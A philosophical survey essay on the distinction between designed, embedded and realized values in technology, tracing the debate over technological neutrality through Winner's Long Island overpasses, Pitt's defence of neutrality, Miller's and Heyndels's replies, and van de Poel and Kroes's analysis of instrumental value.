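# Designed, Realized and Embedded Values in Technology

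## What designed, realized and embedded value mean

Designed value, realized value and embedded value are terms from the philosophy of technology for different ways in which a technology can be connected with something good, such as safety, health or privacy. Its makers may have aimed at that good, the technology may serve it when people use it properly, and it may or may not bring the good about in actual use. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, drew the distinction in 2014 for ordinary technical objects, partly to answer the claim that technology is neutral and only its use is good or bad. In 2020 van de Poel extended it to AI systems, including the people and rules they depend on.

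One of van de Poel and Kroes's examples is the speed bump. Engineers put speed bumps on residential streets to slow cars down, because slower traffic is safer. When drivers slow down as intended, the street becomes safer. If someone builds a bump of the same design into a racing track to make the course harder, drivers try to cross it as fast as their skill allows, and the bump may not improve safety at all.

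The designed value of the speed bump is the value its designers aim to build into it, which is traffic safety. Its realized value is the value it brings about in actual use, which is safety on the street but perhaps only excitement on the track. Its embedded value is the value it serves when used properly, because its designers made it for that value. The bump on the track can therefore still have safety as its embedded value, even if it fails to realize it.

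The word "value" alone doesn't distinguish between designed, realized and embedded value. Suppose engineers make a speed bump so shallow that drivers hardly feel it. They designed it for safety, but it doesn't serve safety however well people use it, so the value was never embedded. Or suppose a tree root pushes up the asphalt and cars slow down for the bump. The street becomes safer, though nobody designed the bump. In each case, the answer to whether the bump "has the value of safety" could be yes or no, depending on which notion of value is meant.

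The three kinds of value also require different evidence. The minutes of a planning meeting can show designed value, because they record what the engineers intended. Accident figures are evidence of realized value, and they exist only once cars are driving over the speed bump. Studying embedded value means examining the bump together with the way drivers are supposed to drive over it, which can begin before the street opens. One crash would not settle whether the bump has embedded value, since the driver may have been drunk or the road icy.

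### Value, norm and reason

Philosophers use "value" for what is good or desirable. Values belong to the evaluative side of ethics, where people judge things good or bad, beautiful or ugly. Norms and reasons belong to the side that concerns what to do. A norm requires, permits or forbids something. A reason counts for or against an action, a belief or an aim, but usually doesn't settle the question alone, because there may be opposing reasons. On the residential street, traffic safety is a value, "drive slowly here" is a norm, and the chance that a child runs into the road is a reason to brake.

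Van de Poel and Kroes assume that if a thing is valuable in some respect, people have reasons of some kind to respond to it positively, for instance by using, protecting or admiring it. They leave open whether the value explains the reasons or the reverse. For the speed bump, the positive response is to slow down. A driver who races over it for the thrill has misunderstood its purpose or does not care about it.

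Van de Poel and Kroes consider the objection that drivers in a residential street have reason to slow down anyway, with or without a bump. They answer that the bump gives an additional reason, which comes mainly from its safety function and only secondarily from the discomfort of a hard jolt. This answer is easiest to accept where the bump marks a danger the driver cannot see, such as a school exit behind a hedge. It is harder to say what the bump adds for a careful driver who already knows the street. Scheele (2006) argued in *Social Norms in Artefact Use* that some norms for using an object come from the social setting and others from the object's proper function, and that proper functions supply "institutional reasons" for use. On that view, the careful driver's extra reason would rest on an established practice with speed bumps as well as on the physical bump.

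What people value is separate from what is valuable. The thrill-seeking driver values the speed bump, and a resident kept awake by rattling vans may loathe it, but neither attitude determines whether the bump is good for anything. Van de Poel (2020) points out that people sometimes value things they know they should not, and sometimes fail to value things that deserve it. He therefore ties value to normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of a response whether or not anyone acts on them. So surveying drivers about how much they like speed bumps cannot show which values the bumps have.

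### Artefacts, use plans and proper use

A technical artefact is a physical object made to fulfil a practical function. Kroes and other philosophers in Delft describe it as having a dual nature because it must have both a physical structure and a function. The ridge over the tree root may have the same height and width as a speed bump, but it is not an artefact because it has no function. An object's structure belongs to the object itself, while its function depends on what people intend. Van de Poel and Kroes hold that the designers' intentions, rather than the users', determine what kind of artefact something is.

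*Technological Understanding* (2025) builds on this definition of artefacts and adds the physical phenomena that a device exploits. It also separates an artefact's ultimate aim, such as better medical diagnosis, from the direct aim that the designers work towards, which is often only a partial way of reaching the ultimate one. The speed bump's ultimate aim is traffic safety, and its direct aim is slower cars. If slowing cars at that spot turns out to be a poor way to improve safety, that can explain part of the gap between designed and embedded value.

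The definition of embedded value also depends on the idea of proper use, for which van de Poel and Kroes draw on the work of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. *Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes 2003) starts from what users want to achieve, whereas the usual account of engineering has designers turn a required function into a description of an object. The designer takes a user's goal, settles on the closest version of it that seems attainable, and works out a series of actions that would achieve it, called the use plan. The plan often involves an object that does not exist yet, in which case the designer also describes the object.

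Their example is a plan for drying hair with a blow-dryer. The user fetches the dryer, plugs it in, switches it on, moves it to blow warm air over the hair while rubbing the hair, switches it off, unplugs it and puts it away. Only some of the order matters. Unplugging the dryer before the hair is dry defeats the purpose, but the user can switch it off before or after unplugging it. A user who follows the plan sensibly also believes that the circumstances are suitable (there is electricity) and that he or she has the skill to carry it out.

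Vermaas and Houkes then define a function in terms of the use plan, as a physical or chemical capacity that people believe the artefact has and believe helps the plan reach its goal. This limits what counts as a function. Saws spread sawdust, but that is not one of their functions, because no ordinary use plan for saws has it as a goal. Proving the designer's cleverness is not a function of an ingenious saw either, even if the designer hoped the saw would do so.

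Proper use is use that follows the designed plan, by competent users in suitable circumstances. Vermaas and Houkes separate it from rational use, in which the user chooses means that suit the goal:

- Drying hair with a blow-dryer in the ordinary way is both proper and, if the dryer is any good, rational.
- Running the dryer so that its hum soothes a baby is rational, as one of the two philosophers reports from experience, but it is probably improper.
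- Following the designer's plan to the letter is proper even when the plan is a bad one. Users can only hope that it is as safe and effective as the designer thinks.
- Drying one's hair in the shower is improper and irrational.

Calling a use "improper" is therefore a weaker criticism than it sounds. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, traces the label to a division of labour in which society and the law favour the plans of professional designers, as when a warranty excludes damage from improper use. An amateur's plan may work just as well. For example, it was gardeners rather than brewers who discovered that beer keeps slugs off vegetables. For Houkes, anyone who works out a new plan and passes it on to others is a designer.

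This makes the racing track example awkward. Organisers who build a speed bump into the course and explain it to the drivers have made a new use plan for a familiar object. Crossing the bump at full speed is improper under the road engineers' plan but proper under the organisers' plan. Van de Poel and Kroes treat the track as an unusual context of use and, in effect, judge proper use by the road engineers' plan. Any claim about embedded value requires such a choice, because use is proper or improper only relative to a particular plan.

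Designers also have to communicate the plan to users. Houkes describes a driver who trades in her old car for the same model with a catalytic converter and keeps using leaded fuel, which clogs the converter. The poor performance is her fault if the maker told her about the change, but not if she had no way of knowing. Manuals and training are the obvious ways to communicate a plan, but many products steer people through their physical shape, sometimes without their noticing. Houkes cites the speed bump as a well-known example. It has no manual, but drivers who don't understand its purpose at first will feel the jolt.

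However, Houkes and Vermaas's analysis does not supply the values. Its main standards are effectiveness and efficiency. Houkes leaves safety out of the basic analysis because fastening a seat belt before setting off makes driving safer but not more effective. Van de Poel and Kroes can rely on a use plan to determine what counts as proper use of a speed bump, but they have to argue separately that the bump serves something morally important.

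### The competing vocabularies

Writers use different names for these notions. Van de Poel and Kroes (2014) called them intended, embodied and realized value, and van de Poel used the same terms in 2020. Pedeferri (2021) calls them designed, embedded and realized value in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a summary of the 2020 paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

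| Term | Van de Poel and Kroes's term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Designed value | Intended value | The value the designers aim to build in |
| Embedded value | Embodied value | The value the technology serves in proper use because they designed it for that value |
| Realized value | Realized value | The value the technology brings about in actual use |

In the 2020 paper, embedding a value is what designers do, and the technology embodies the value if they succeed. An "embedded value" is one they have successfully embedded, so the term means the same as "embodied value". Van de Poel has since mixed the words, warning in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023) that AI systems may "disembody their initial embedded values", that is, change so that they no longer serve those values.

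"Realized value" is easier to misread because its meaning differs between papers. Van de Poel and Kroes use it for what happens in practice. Pedeferri uses it for what the appropriate use of a system is "prone to bring about", and defines embedded value as value that is both designed and realized. This works with his own sense of "realized". But combining his definition of embedded value with van de Poel and Kroes's sense of "realized" implies that a well-made speed bump loses its embedded value whenever drivers ignore it, which they deny. Pedeferri's definition also leaves no term for what happens in practice. He seems to need one, since he suggests that when an intended value "is not realized" people may have to change how they use the system, and that advice makes most sense if "realized" refers to practice.

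The abstract of the 2014 chapter could also mislead readers, because it describes embodied value as the value "designed into the artifact", which sounds like designed value. Here, "designed into" means that the design succeeded and the artefact can now serve the value. Designed value is only the value the designers were trying to achieve, so the engineers with the shallow ridge had a designed value too.

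Later work has stretched the terms further. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the distinction to sort the values in 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. It still treats realized values as outcomes observed in practice, but at one point it describes embodied values simply as those "integrated into" a system's design and implementation, which drops the test of whether the system serves the value in proper use. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023), on designing chatbots, takes embodied values to be those that show up in prototypes and other intermediate products, which makes embodiment a stage in a project. A prototype may be useful evidence, but the original question is whether the finished technology serves the value.

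IEEE 7000, a standard for building ethical values into systems, has a related term, "value disposition". *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000TM* (2022) explains that this is a characteristic of a system that enables or inhibits a value. For example, a large help button in a shop's app that summons staff is a disposition that enables the value of helpfulness. Like embedded value, the term separates what a system makes possible from what then happens. But a disposition can also work against a value, and its definition doesn't mention the designers' intentions. The ridge over the tree root also slows cars, but for van de Poel and Kroes that is not enough to give it an embedded value.

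## 1980–2014: the dispute over whether technology is neutral

Philosophers argued about whether an artefact can have a moral value at all before they asked how it comes to have an embedded value. According to the neutrality thesis, it cannot, and only the use of artefacts is good or bad. Someone can use a knife to commit murder or to peel an orange for a starving person, but on this view the knife itself is neither good nor bad. The American National Rifle Association turned the idea into the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people."

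Many people outside philosophy take it for granted that technology is neutral. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who writes that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Her example is GPS, which engineers invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps couriers deliver pizzas.

The dispute matters for regulation. Introna (2014), in *Towards a Post-human Intra-actional Account of Sociomaterial Agency*, notes that if the problem is only that people use technology badly, governments should regulate its use, for instance through training and limits on access, but if the design is at fault, they should regulate design.

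### Moses's overpasses

The American political theorist Langdon Winner made the most famous argument against neutrality in his 1980 paper *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He began with the overpasses on Long Island, east of New York City. Many are very low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the edge of the road. Winner claimed that about two hundred of them were low on purpose. Robert Moses, the official behind much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s, supposedly wanted to keep buses off his parkways, the landscaped roads towards the beaches. Poor and black New Yorkers relied on buses, so the bridges would keep them away from Jones Beach, a park that Moses had created.

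If the story is true, Moses built a social aim into the height of the bridges, and the height continued to serve that aim after people stopped noticing it. This is awkward for the neutrality thesis because drivers do nothing wrong by passing under the bridges, so the injustice does not lie in how people use them.

Hidden motives were only part of Winner's case. He thought the most important examples go beyond the categories of "intended" and "unintended", because a technology can favour some groups long before anyone uses it. He also argued that some technologies, such as nuclear power, require a particular kind of political order. But the bridges were the example other writers retold.

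In *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges examined the evidence for the story. He reports that Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and that Caro relied on two conversations. One was with Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, whom Moses had supposedly told to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, who remembered measuring a bridge with a yardstick, finding it eleven feet high at the edge, and realizing "what the old son of a gun had done". Koppelman inferred the motive from the height, so his account adds little to Shapiro's. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive.

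Joerges also doubted that the bridges had the effect Winner described. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, so black families could reach the beaches by other routes. Few did, for reasons that had little to do with bridges. Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead.

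Joerges's most damaging point is that American parkways banned buses and trucks, so higher bridges alone would not have let the buses in. The ban went back to the nineteenth century, when parkways were drives through long, thin parks, and he knew of only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Engineers therefore had little reason to pay for clearance that no permitted vehicle needed.

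This does not clear Moses. He vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, and an official who wanted the exclusion to last might well prefer concrete bridges to a rule that a successor could repeal. Joerges calls Moses "an undemocratic scoundrel" but disputes that the bridges are good evidence of it.

Steve Woolgar, another sociologist, raised a different objection, which would apply even if Caro had every fact right. He argued in 1991 that Winner treats one effect of the bridges as definite, although what a technology does is always open to competing interpretations. In 1999 he and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges in an article whose title includes the bridges among the field's "urban legends", and Joerges answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999). Woolgar's objection is a useful warning against inferring social effects from a design alone, but it has limits, because a twelve-foot bus does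 not fit under a nine-foot bridge on any interpretation.

Winner (2020) repeats the story in the preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor*, with Koppelman as the source for Moses's intention. He places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, which, according to Joerges, was a separate highway that Moses built alongside the parkways to relieve congestion. Winner adds that, whatever readers think of the bridges, they can inspire a search for other examples. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) still begin with the bridges before turning to social media algorithms.

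Even if the story is fiction, Heyndels argues, it is enough to refute the neutrality thesis, because the thesis claims that artefacts can never have values and a merely possible counterexample would show that they can. In the fictional version, a planner wants to keep poor people away from a beach, so he orders a bridge too low for buses over the only road there, and the plan works for fifty years. This version provides no evidence of how often planners do such things or how reliably they succeed. It also doesn't settle the dispute by itself, since a defender of neutrality can accept every event in it and still say that the prejudice belongs to the planner and not to the bridge.

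### Designing for values

While Winner's critics were checking his history, researchers in computing had begun to treat values as a practical design problem. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design, starting with work she published in 1996. They asked designers to consider moral values throughout a project and to combine three kinds of inquiry. In conceptual work, designers identify the people a technology will affect and the values at stake for them. In empirical work, they study how those people understand and act on those values. In technical work, they examine which features of the technology support or hinder the values.

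Advocates of the approach thought that designers already worked with values, but with too few. As Introna summarizes their complaint, most designers uncritically adopt values such as economy and efficiency, which reflect the interests of a privileged group. A Northeastern University site on value sensitive design gives the usual argument that designers cannot avoid working with values: hardware and software result from many decisions, and these express the values of the people who make them.

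Mary Flanagan, Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum turned the idea into a working method in "Embodying Values in Technology" (2008). Designers discover which values matter to the project, translate them into concrete features, and then verify that the result serves them. One of their cases was a computer game for teaching girls to program. Its design documents named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values.

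The method's verification step makes sense only if values can be built in. If a value existed only in the designers' minds, the team could check only whether the designers were sincere. The team must be able to find that it wanted gender equity but built a game that does nothing for it, which is the gap between designed and embedded value. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore call the idea that designers can put values into artefacts a central tenet of value sensitive design, and they wrote their 2014 chapter to test whether it is true.

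Friedman and her colleagues more cautiously held that a technology's features "more readily support certain values and hinder others", while its actual use depends on people's goals. Supporters of neutrality could accept much of this, just as they could accept that a flat roof supports sunbathing more readily than a steep one. The open question is whether supporting a value ever amounts to having it.

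### Pitt's defence of neutrality

In "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014), Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, accepts that people build things to further their values but denies that the things themselves contain those values.

Pitt first defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, where the endorsement motivates action. Unlike a goal, a value continues to guide people after they achieve it. Someone who values honesty, for example, is still guided by it even after an occasional lie. A concrete bridge cannot endorse anything or have motives, so it cannot have values under this definition. Pitt recognizes that winning by definition alone would be "cheating", and he offers further arguments.

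One of Pitt's arguments against embedded values is that nobody can find them in the artifact. He imagines a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses and asks the reader to point to the racism in it. The reader can point to the marked height, but the drawing also gives many other measurements, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in it shows which numbers reflect prejudice and which are only engineering. Pitt doesn't find racism in the finished bridge either, since it consists of bricks, stones and pavement. If Moses was prejudiced, his prejudice explains why the bridge is low, but Pitt sees no reason to say that the bridge is prejudiced too.

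Pitt also asks whose value a technology would contain. The football stadium at Virginia Tech stands for prestige to the university's president, for everything good about the university to its supporters, and for a possible professional career to the players. Pitt thinks these values all belong to the people who look at the stadium, and that none is in the stadium itself.

Pitt's last argument starts from the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 claim that scientists make value judgements whenever they choose which hypothesis to test or accept. Pitt extends this claim to every decision. When a company bids to build a device, for example, managers weigh the cost, the design team argues over proposals, the customer asks for changes, and others decide about production and marketing. If the values involved in all these decisions pass into the product, it contains so many that picking out one is arbitrary.

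Pitt's case is strongest against claims that a technology embodies a single value. The engineers of a speed bump want safety, the council wants to save money, the contractor wants a profit and the residents want quiet. Anyone who says that the bump embodies safety has to explain why it doesn't also embody profit. And once we know what everyone wanted, how high the bump is and what cars do when they reach it, saying that it "embodies safety" seems to add no further fact. The argument on the Northeastern site doesn't answer this, because Pitt starts from the same premise, that every design decision expresses values, and concludes that talk of embedded values is empty.

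Pitt ends by separating three versions of the neutrality thesis:

- **Denial:** artefacts do not have values embedded in them.
- **Triviality:** even if artefacts could embody values, there would be so many that saying so would tell us nothing significant.
- **Agnosticism:** we don't know whether artefacts embody values, because we don't know what values look like.

He calls denial "a very strong claim" and says that triviality is the version he has defended most seriously. A critic who refutes denial may not have refuted triviality.

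### Miller's and Heyndels's replies

Boaz Miller, a philosopher of science and technology, wrote the most detailed answer to Pitt, *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021). The paper reconstructs Pitt's argument from two premises. The detection premise is that an artefact non-trivially embodies a value only if someone can identify that value empirically from the artefact. The invisibility premise is that nobody can do so. Together, the premises imply that artefacts embody values trivially or not at all.

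In response to the detection premise, Miller argues that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can find it. He gives the example of a blind admirer of archery, who may be unable to recognize an excellent archer. Another example is city benches with bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down and work partly because most passers-by never notice their purpose. Miller also rejects Pitt's definition of value. A person can value the beauty of mathematics without being moved to do anything about it, so Miller defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. This definition leaves open whether an object can embody a value.

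Heyndels, who also rejects neutrality, thinks these examples fail. The blind admirer might recognize a good archer from the way the archer talks, or by feeling how steadily the archer draws the bow. Even if she could not, others could, and the premise requires only that somebody can. The bench shows only that a value can be hard to notice. Heyndels is right about the examples, because Miller needed an embedded value that nobody could ever detect, and he does not provide one. But Pitt also gives little argument for the detection premise.

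Miller has a stronger case against the invisibility premise, because he can list ways people identify values. Design documents sometimes state them, as with the programming game. Consequences can reveal them, as when a 2009 video showed a Hewlett-Packard camera following a white woman's face but not a black man's. Asking why an object has an odd feature can also help, and Miller notes that Winner's own inquiry began that way. He answers the objection that this is reasoning rather than observation by saying that science works similarly. J. J. Thomson, for example, needed theory to get from observations of water drops near charged plates to the discovery of the electron.

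He then offers a sufficient condition. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if performing that function effectively requires certain physical features, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The speed bump easily meets this condition, since few people would put a ridge across a road for any other reason. The condition is not necessary. Miller says the Hewlett-Packard camera does not meet it, though he still thinks the camera reveals its makers' values.

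The condition is demanding because it requires that nothing else justify the features, and Moses's real bridges probably don't meet it. If parkways excluded buses anyway, saving money was a reasonable justification for building the bridges low. Miller avoids this problem by assuming, for the sake of argument, that Winner's story is true. The benches are also a less clear example than they seem, because a city could say that the bars help elderly people stand up.

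Miller answers the triviality objection by arguing that values in artefacts last. Attitudes to race in America have changed greatly since Moses built his parkways, he argues, but the bridges are still as low as they were. The New York subway's many stairs and narrow platforms make it practically impossible to adapt for disabled passengers now. In 2016 the US government still controlled its nuclear weapons with 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks. These cases show that design decisions can have effects long after the people who made them are gone. They don't answer Pitt's question about selection, because the contractor's cost-cutting lasts as long as the engineer's concern for safety. Miller's sufficient condition answers it better, because it singles out safety as the value in the speed bump. Safety explains the ridge, whereas the contractor could have made a profit on a flat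 road.

Miller and Pitt also disagree about responsibility. Pitt suspects that people who deny neutrality want to blame machines for their own actions. If a car's brakes fail and a child is hurt, he says, the fault lies with an owner who neglected them or with the people who made, fitted or inspected them. Miller replies that the neutrality thesis is just as useful for escaping blame. He cites the philosopher Eric Katz on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as an apolitical technician. Katz also studied the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which had extra chambers to speed up the work and, unlike ordinary cremation furnaces, did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart. Those features are hard to describe fully without mentioning their purpose.

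Heyndels builds his own argument on this connection between features and purpose. He thinks Pitt fails to find values because he treats artefacts as only physical objects, with a mass, a shape and a location. On the Delft account, which Heyndels adopts, artefacts also have functions. A lump of steel on a stick can be defective only if it is supposed to do something, as a hammer is. Pitt looks for values in a bridge's blueprint and finds none, but no arrow on the drawing marks the bridge's function either, and few people would conclude that bridges have no function.

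Researchers routinely identify functions empirically. Biologists do this for hearts and historians for artefacts, as in the dispute between Caro and Joerges over what the overpasses were for. Sociologists also find functions that nobody intended, such as strengthening a tribe's sense of identity, as a totem pole does. Heyndels argues that an artefact embodies a value if its makers intended it to have the corresponding morally good or bad function and most people go on using it for that function. His clear cases are sea dikes and gas chambers.

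The weak point is the step from function to value. Historians can establish that a planner meant a bridge to keep buses out, but calling this unjust is a moral judgement. Pitt could accept that the bridge has this function and still insist that people supply the judgement. Heyndels has a fair answer to part of this. A value is what people endorse, such as fairness, and not their act of endorsing it, so Pitt cannot rule out embedded values just by pointing out that bridges endorse nothing. But Heyndels still needs to explain why a good function makes the object good, and not only its makers or users.

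Miller and Heyndels both answer agnosticism successfully, because they describe workable ways of finding out which values an artefact serves. They also seriously weaken denial. Miller removes the definition that made it true automatically, and Heyndels explains why looking for values among bricks was the wrong test. Triviality is the hardest of the three to refute. Heyndels deliberately leaves it aside, and durability does not answer it. It fails for artefacts with one clear moral function, such as a dike or a speed bump, because the function singles out one value from the many that went into the design, but Pitt may still be right about the Virginia Tech stadium.

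### Artefacts as moral agents

Other philosophers reject neutrality because they see artefacts as a kind of moral agent, or at least as sharing in moral agency. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies shape both people and their situation. In his view, a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman and the opponent into a potential victim, so the agency behind a shooting belongs to the person and the gun together. Miller is sympathetic but doubts that this would persuade everyone. He carried a rifle for about three years of military service and felt as if he were carrying "a heavy broomstick", while the writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero.

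Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They proposed that a system can count as a moral agent, even without a mind or free will, if it interacts with its surroundings, changes its state without outside prompting, adapts its own rules and can cause moral good or harm. They distinguished being the source of a wrong from being responsible for it, so software could be a moral agent without being to blame for the harm it causes.

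According to Introna's summary, Deborah Johnson (2006) took a middle position. She argued that computers are moral entities, because designers build intentions into them, but not moral agents, because they cannot freely form intentions of their own. A speed bump does not come close to meeting Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency, but systems that learn might meet them. In an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, John Danaher (2017) names agency as the one obvious way technology could stop being neutral.

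Van de Poel and Kroes do not attribute agency to technology, and their account does not need to. An object can give people reasons for a positive response without choosing or doing anything. A dike can be good for the people behind it even though it makes no sense to praise its conduct. Separating value from agency also answers Pitt's worry about excuses, because responsibility stays with the people who design, build and use the dike. But Pitt would agree that a dike is useful, so van de Poel and Kroes still had to say which kind of value the neutrality thesis denies.

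## 2014: which kind of value an artefact could carry

In *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014), van de Poel and Kroes spend about half of the chapter working out which version of the neutrality thesis is worth refuting. They start with the loosest one:

N: Technology is morally neutral.

To make N more precise, they take technology to be a collection of technical artefacts, and they count a thing as morally neutral if and only if it embodies no moral values. Value sensitive design doesn't require every artefact to embody a moral value. It requires only that designers can deliberately make some artefacts that do. A thesis that threatens the approach has to rule this out:

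N1: Technical artefacts cannot embody moral values.

The most obvious defence of N1 is that artefacts are mere instruments, whose moral significance comes only from the ends people use them for. Van de Poel and Kroes find two claims in this defence, and a person could accept either one without the other. The first is that an artefact can be valuable only as a means. The second is that it can be valuable only in relation to something outside it, such as a user's goal.

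### Moore, Korsgaard and the four kinds of value

The British philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that goodness is objective and cannot be defined in simpler terms, combined these two ideas in the early twentieth century. For Moore, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, so an exact copy would have the same value in any circumstances. He also assumed that only things good for their own sake have intrinsic value, because a useful thing gets its value from whatever it is useful for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes his test, which is to imagine the thing existing "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would be good. Many philosophers have thought that pleasure passes this test. A hammer seems to fail it, since a hammer would be no use in a universe without nails or carpenters.

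Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that philosophers had confused two distinctions. One is between final goods, which are ends, and instrumental goods, which are means. The other is between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Langton (2007) presents the first as concerning what people value things for, and the second as concerning whether things have their value in themselves.

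Once the contrasts are separate, a thing can be good for its own sake and still owe its goodness to something else. Van de Poel and Kroes give the example of happiness as Kant understood it. Happiness is an end, not a means, but it is good only if it comes from a good will. Korsgaard's own examples include mink coats and "gorgeously enamelled frying pans". People may choose such a pan partly for its own sake, but only if it is useful.

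Van de Poel and Kroes combine the two contrasts to get four kinds of value. They leave open whether all four make sense, and one has no obvious example.

| | Intrinsic (depends only on the thing's own properties) | Extrinsic (depends on its relations to other things) |
|---|---|---|
| Final (for its own sake) | Pleasure, on the traditional view | A rare stamp, or happiness for Kant |
| Instrumental (as a means) | No clear example | A knife's value for cutting |

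A knife's sharpness is useful only if there is something softer to cut and someone able to hold the handle. Its instrumental value therefore seems to depend on things outside the knife, even though the sharp edge belongs to the knife itself. If Moore was right that useful things always get their value from elsewhere, nothing can have intrinsic instrumental value.

The table also simplifies these distinctions. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2015), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Value*, warns that defining extrinsic value as any value that isn't intrinsic groups very different kinds of value together. The word "instrumental" has a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reassuring medical result is good because it indicates health, but it isn't a means to health. If a frying pan can be good for its own sake partly because it is useful, then something can be a means and also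 have final value.

### The link between values and reasons

To decide which kind of value the neutrality thesis concerns, van de Poel and Kroes need a way to tell whether a thing is valuable. They use their assumption V: if x is valuable in some respect, people have reasons of some kind to respond positively to x. The right response, such as promoting, enjoying or loving x, depends on the value and the situation.

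Philosophers disagree about what explains this link. Consequentialists hold that values come first, and that people have reason to do whatever brings about more value. Joseph Raz also puts values first but thinks that the right response to some of them is to admire or enjoy them rather than increase them. Elizabeth Anderson reverses the order, arguing that calling a thing good amounts to saying that it is rational to take a favourable attitude towards it. T. M. Scanlon argues that a thing's goodness does not itself provide a reason, because being good consists in having other properties that do. V is compatible with all of these theories.

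V works as a test in only one direction. If nobody has a reason to respond positively to a thing, the thing has no value. But such a reason doesn't prove that the thing has value. Suppose Anna promises to give Ben an old umbrella tomorrow. She now has a reason to protect it from thieves, and protecting something is a positive response. But her reason comes from the promise and would hold even if the umbrella were worthless. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason, because it comes from something other than the thing itself.

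The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case, in which an evil demon threatens you with severe suffering unless you value him for his own sake. The threat gives you a good reason to value him but doesn't make him good.

These cases are easy because a promise or a threat could give people a reason to favour almost anything. The source of the reason is harder to identify when an artefact protects something else of value. People have reason to look after a sea dike, but we can't tell from V whether that reason comes from the dike or from the people living behind it.

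Some philosophers reject V itself. Krister Bykvist's counterexample is a state of affairs in which there are happy egrets and nobody welcomes this. It seems good, but nobody can welcome it, because welcoming it would make it false. The case is a problem for a general theory of value, but not much of one for van de Poel and Kroes, because people can respond to speed bumps and dikes.

### Is instrumental value a value at all?

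Van de Poel and Kroes think that N1 isn't about instrumental value, because many of N1's defenders agree that artefacts are useful. They also suggest a more fundamental reason, which is that instrumental value may not be a value at all. Moore, W. D. Ross and Jonathan Dancy held this view. On one version of it, to say that a knife has instrumental value is only to say that it is a means to something.

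Their argument applies V to the knife. If the knife's usefulness for cutting is a value, it should give people reasons for a positive response, such as using it. Someone with nothing to cut has no such reason. Raz, Scanlon and Dancy argue that wanting to do something is not in itself a reason to do it, so a desire to cut something does not supply the reason either. A sudden urge to slice up the sofa, for example, is no reason to slice it up, and so no reason to fetch the knife. There may be a good reason to cut something, but it comes from something other than the desire.

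In an appendix, van de Poel and Kroes consider what people mean by "a good knife", using an analysis by their Delft colleague Maarten Franssen. He had published an earlier version in 2006. A good drill can't simply be a drill that people have reason to use, as Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, points out, because whether they do depends on whether they need a drill in the first place. He therefore makes the reason conditional. Where K is a kind of artefact, such as a knife, "x is a good K" means roughly this:

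- x has certain features, and
- because of those features, anyone who wishes to achieve the result that Ks are for has a reason to use x.

Franssen adds that the user must know the use plan and meet its conditions. Otherwise, a good car would give a twelve-year-old a reason to drive to school. The restriction to what Ks are for also matters, because a burnt-out iron is useless for ironing but still makes a good paperweight. In this analysis, facts about usefulness are normative because they affect what people with certain wishes have reason to do.

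The 2009 version, which van de Poel and Kroes discuss, differs slightly from the 2006 version, in which a person's wish to cut gives her a reason to use the knife. In the 2009 version, the knife's features make it the case that her wish "recommends" using the knife. This term, which comes from John Broome, means that she has a reason to see to it that, if she wishes to cut, she uses the knife. She can do that either by using the knife or by giving up the wish.

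Van de Poel and Kroes argue that this reason comes from rationality, which requires or recommends that people take suitable means to their ends. It doesn't come from the value of the knife. So it is the wrong kind of reason, and the knife's usefulness fails the test for being a value.

Franssen also doubts that instrumental value is a full kind of value, but for a different reason. In *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly… and the Poor*, Franssen (2014) argues that using a thing is neither a positive nor a negative response to it. A knife's sharpness bears on what to do with the knife, but not directly on what attitude to take towards it. Van de Poel and Kroes find this unconvincing because using an artefact takes effort, and people who need a good knife also have reason to buy, keep and maintain it, all of which look like positive responses.

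Franssen also points out that a good state of affairs is a state of affairs and is good, whereas a good saw isn't simply a saw that is good. It is good as a saw and may be useless as a knife. This shows two different uses of "good". But Peter Geach used a similar observation about good singers to argue that nothing is simply good, only good as a thing of some kind. If Geach were right, the problem would extend to final value too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies to him, so the observation about saws doesn't settle much by itself.

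The argument about the knife works best for idle wishes. A surgeon who must operate to save a patient has a reason to cut regardless of what she wants, and the sharpness of the scalpel helps to explain why she should use it instead of a butter knife. Franssen (2014) allows for this by giving the reason to someone with a "reasonable need", whereas his earlier formula mentioned only a wish.

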